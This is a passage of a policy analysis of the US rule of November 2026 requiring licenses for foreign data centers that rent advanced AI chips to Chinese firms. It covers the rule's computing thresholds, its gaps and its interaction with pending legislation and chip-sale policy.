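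The warning is more serious for the end of the decade. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei might then have chips to spare for Southeast Asia. Operators replace their chips every few years, so those who resent American rules today could switch to Huawei then. Huawei already has a strong presence in many of these markets through its phones and other devices, and Brookings thinks this would help it sell data centers there.

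Large chip sales could make that competition start sooner. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and warns that Chinese companies could then build data centers around the world to compete with American ones. Renting carries less of this risk. A Chinese cloud company could resell rented capacity to a customer in Jakarta if its contract allowed, but it would be competing with its own supplier, which could stop renting to it.

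## Licensing rentals: the US rule of November 2026

A government can require providers to get a license for rentals instead of allowing them all or banning them. Officials then learn about large rentals before they begin, and they can refuse some and attach conditions to others. The fewer licenses they grant and the longer they take to decide, the closer licensing comes to a ban.

The United States adopted such a system on November 19, 2026, when the remote-access rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. (The government now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI.") Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Commerce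 Department issued the 132-page rule without first notifying the public or inviting comment. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but companies must obey the rule in the meantime.

### Which rentals need a license

BIS regulated the chips that providers use, without entirely abandoning its position that renting out computing power is a service outside the export rules. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data center itself may be in Norway or Japan. Johnson mistakenly describes the covered data centers as being in the embargoed countries.

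The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Japanese cloud company bought 5,000 B200s in 2025 for Japanese customers and wants to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent in 2027. The chips would stay where they are, but export law treats a change in their use as an "in-country transfer," so the company would need a license first. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American content does not apply.

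In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

Existing services above the limit need a license by February 17, 2027. For continuing without one, BIS threatens "future export restrictions," which is vaguer than the civil and criminal penalties for exporting chips without a license. BIS may have chosen the softer threat because its authority over a service that is already running is less certain.

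The rule makes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online store displays, which BIS considers less dangerous. The exception could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose main product, TikTok, depends on recommendations. But a customer can switch the same B200s from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, and a provider that does not inspect its customers' programs would have trouble noticing.

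### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 has one of 36,000, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or 12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, renting 333 B200s would cost about $27 million over the whole contract. Every large rental that journalists have described is well above the limit. The table counts each Blackwell chip as a B200, which probably understates the GB300s.

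| Reported rental | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia, 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance in Norway, 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent in Indonesia, 6,000 GB300s | 216 million | 18 |
| Tencent's Japanese provider, 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

The limit applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A provider could rent 333 B200s to a customer for years without a license, but would need one to rent out 400 for a weekend. Heim and Egan had proposed counting chip-hours, which would have required a license for the first rental but not the second.

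A firm that stays just under the limit can rent 333 B200s, which at 40 percent utilization perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Kimi K3's main training run, if it took 0.9 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, would take one to two and a half years on these chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The limit therefore seems low enough to keep a firm from training a competitive model in time on a single unlicensed rental, though the firm could still fine-tune a model that someone else had published.

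#### Splitting a rental

The rule counts linked data centers as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 300 B200s in each of seven connected buildings.

A customer that rents 300 B200s from each of seven unconnected companies might stay within the rule, since no provider would exceed the limit. The combined 2,100 chips would be about enough to serve K3 to ten million people a day. Splitting the chips this way suits inference better than training. If the customer connected the sites to train one model, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centers.

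It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" with Chinese headquarters and in another to "companies." A data center could rent 300 B200s to each of ten Chinese firms without a license if the limit is per customer, but to only one of them if it is a total. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the way it adds up linked sites key subjects for industry comments.

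### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement applies whether or not anyone expects a Chinese customer. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

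This makes it harder for a provider to keep its customers secret. In Norway, BIS relies largely on companies to recognize that they need a license and apply for one. In Malaysia, it can now examine the shipment first and ask who will use the chips. It could also attach conditions, such as regular reports on the largest customers' chip-hours.

Chips shipped to American companies are exempt from the license requirement, so Amazon can bring B200s into Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the exemption depends on monthly reports. It covers only the shipment, so Amazon would still need the same license as anyone else to rent 1,000 of those chips to Alibaba.

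Over several years, this could shift Southeast Asia's data center business toward American companies and away from local ones, such as Malaysia's. That would help the US government, which can demand records more easily from Amazon than from a local operator.

Washington also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. BIS may restrict their countries' exports to the United States, require licenses for more chips, or lower their standing in the export control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies that take part in evasion. The threat may have influenced Malaysia, which quickly told its data centers to comply.

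### How BIS will judge applications

BIS promises to review applications for rentals "on a case-by-case basis," meaning that officials decide each one without a presumption of approval or denial. This policy is more generous than the one on selling the same chips. BIS still presumes denial for B200s going to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, but it would now consider on its merits a Malaysian company's application for the same chips to rent to that customer.

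The rule's stated purpose suggests what officials are likely to refuse. BIS wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips, and it worries that such models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. BIS also mentions *running* advanced models, so a customer that only wants inference can't count on approval. A retailer's customer service chatbot would presumably be easier to approve than a new general-purpose model. But providers can't reliably tell what a customer is running, so a license that allowed only the chatbot would depend heavily on the customer's honesty.

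Licenses could fill much of the gap in the case for renting, because they give the US government a say in what used to be a private deal. BIS can refuse a license, or suspend or revoke one it has granted. Export licenses also normally expire after four years, so a provider with a seven-year contract would have to apply for another. BIS could also make metering and customer checks conditions of the license.

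Licensing depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) having enough staff to review applications. When BIS opened H200 sales to case-by-case review in January, it expected only about 100 more applications a year. The November rule could easily produce more than that, because it covers large rentals worldwide and most shipments of advanced chips to five countries. A company that needs chips this winter may treat a six-month wait as a refusal. Deals can also fall through without BIS denying an application. Moonshot, for example, dropped its Indonesian deal after BIS announced the rule.

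### Data centers in the United States

The rule almost certainly does not cover a data center in Virginia. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Neither delivering a chip to Virginia nor renting it out there is one of these transactions. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary of the rule and to "third countries" in its press release. In one passage it writes "data centers, wherever located," but that passage is about the same three kinds of transaction, so the phrase most likely means anywhere abroad.

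If a provider links a site in Virginia with one in Malaysia, it is uncertain whether the Virginia chips count toward the total. If they do, 200 B200s at each site would be enough to require a license for the Malaysian ones.

Tencent would therefore need its Japanese provider to get a license for 15,000 B200s, but it could rent the same number in Virginia without one. If the rule leads Chinese firms to move to American data centers, they will be renting where the case for renting is strongest, because both the provider and its records are subject to American law.

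There is little sign that BIS intended this. Its stated concern is American technology in foreign data centers, and if it had wanted to attract Chinese renters to data centers in the United States, it would probably have prepared a way to supervise them. Providers there still have no general duty to identify their customers or report large rentals. The US government could find out a lot, but only if it knew which company to ask.

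Chinese firms may still not rent compute in the United States, since the rule addresses neither American surveillance nor the shortage of space in American data centers. An American provider might also turn down a large Chinese customer to avoid trouble in Congress, even if the rental were legal. But a firm that has just lost its chips in Indonesia may worry less about surveillance than it did a year ago, particularly if it only wants to run a model whose weights it has already published.

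People who favor denial see the same gap as a serious flaw. BIS applies a presumption of denial to the sale of even one B200 to a Chinese company, yet the company can rent thousands of them in data centers near Washington.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House has passed its version, H.R. 2683. The Senate sent its version, S. 3519, to a committee and had not voted on it when BIS issued its rule.

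The act would settle whether BIS may regulate remote access. BIS based the November rule on its existing power over chips, so a provider could argue that BIS was using that power to control a service. Clear authority from Congress would make that argument much weaker. IAPS describes the Senate bill as covering access to controlled items through a cloud service by a company from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, among others. That definition depends on the customer and the kind of service, so it would apparently let BIS license rentals in Virginia as well.

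BIS would still have to decide whether to use the power. If it required licenses for renting from data centers abroad but not from those in the United States, it would be deliberately steering Chinese firms to the United States. It could also require American providers to check and report their Chinese customers but not to get licenses, which would provide information that the present rules don't.

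The two chambers also differ over how much to cover. IAPS reads the House version as including software that customers use over the internet, which could give BIS control over access to American AI models as well as chips. Commerce has already tried to control such access under older powers. It told Anthropic that the company needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere, and Anthropic shut off access to the models. IAPS thinks it is unclear whether existing law covers people who use a model remotely without receiving its weights.

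This dispute could delay the bill, because a senator who wants to stop ByteDance from renting B200s may be reluctant to let the Commerce Department decide who can use a chatbot. IAPS proposes a compromise that would add managed platforms to the Senate bill but still leave out ordinary software.

### Licensed sales and restricted rentals

While BIS was tightening its policy on rentals, it was also allowing some chip sales. The January policy on H200s requires customer checks, lists of remote users and laboratory tests. The exporter must also certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that chip factories will not divert capacity from American orders. Only shipments from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan must go there first.

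In November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses to sell chips to Chinese companies for their sites abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters began to ask whether the requirement still applied. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, says that it did.

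NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* presents this as closing a loophole that the administration had left open for a year, and notes that nobody knows how many chips went through it. BIS maintains that there was never a loophole. It told legitimate data center operators that, until further notice, they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

In May, BIS left in place chips that Chinese companies may have bought without a required license. In November, it gave providers of existing rentals ninety days to get a license, and was prepared to interrupt rentals that had been lawful under its own published opinions. This difference is some of the better evidence for the claim that Washington can undo a rental more easily than a sale.

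The table shows how a Chinese company's options compare in December 2026.

| What the company wants | H200s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| To buy chips for a site in China | License, case-by-case review under the January conditions | License, presumption of denial |
| To buy chips for its own site in Malaysia | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| To rent more than 12,000,000 TPP from a foreign data center | License, case-by-case review | License, case-by-case review |
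| To rent less than that from a foreign data center | No license for the rental | No license for the rental |
| To rent any amount in the United States | Apparently no license | Apparently no license |

Under the US rules, renting is at least as easy as buying for both chips, and much easier for the B200. The year's headlines could suggest that the United States now sells chips to China and refuses to rent them out, the opposite of what Egan and Heim proposed. Policy did move in that direction in 2026, when Washington loosened its policy on sales, which it can't undo, and tightened its policy on rentals, which it can.

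It could also become true in practice. The US government has reportedly approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. If BIS goes on approving such sales and rejects most applications for rentals, Chinese firms will find it easier to get American permission to own chips than to borrow them. (Whether Beijing would let them take delivery is another matter.)

#### Explanations for the difference

BIS calls the November rule a "logical extension of existing controls." Chinese companies could get around the license requirement for buying chips by renting them, which is a good reason to restrict rentals of B200s. This reason is less convincing for the H200, because BIS is willing to let it be exported to China.

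The two policies partly fit a strategy of allowing access to older chips and protecting the newest ones, since the January policy excludes the B200 and most of the large rentals with a known chip type involve Blackwells. But the November limit applies to total computing power, with no allowance for older chips. A Malaysian provider needs a license to rent 800 H200s to Alibaba, even though Alibaba could apply to buy H200s outright. American licenses reportedly let a single Chinese customer buy up to 75,000 H200s, about a hundred times the computing power at which a rental needs a license. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is the most a customer may buy and the second is the point at which BIS starts to review a rental.

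The present arrangement is close to what the House Select Committee on the CCP had asked for. The committee argued that remote access is equivalent to an export, which would justify treating the two alike. The US now roughly does this for the H200 by reviewing both case by case.

Other explanations are political. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." If Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule quickly in response to a scandal, they may never have compared it with the policy on H200 sales. This is speculation, but it would explain why the two fit together poorly.

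The quantities make the difference easier to defend. By the autumn, Chinese firms were renting about a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia had sold them fewer than 30,000 H200s in the quarter that ended in July. Blocking H200 sales in November 2026 would therefore have done very little to reduce China's access to American compute. A license requirement for rentals let Washington limit that access without refusing every customer.
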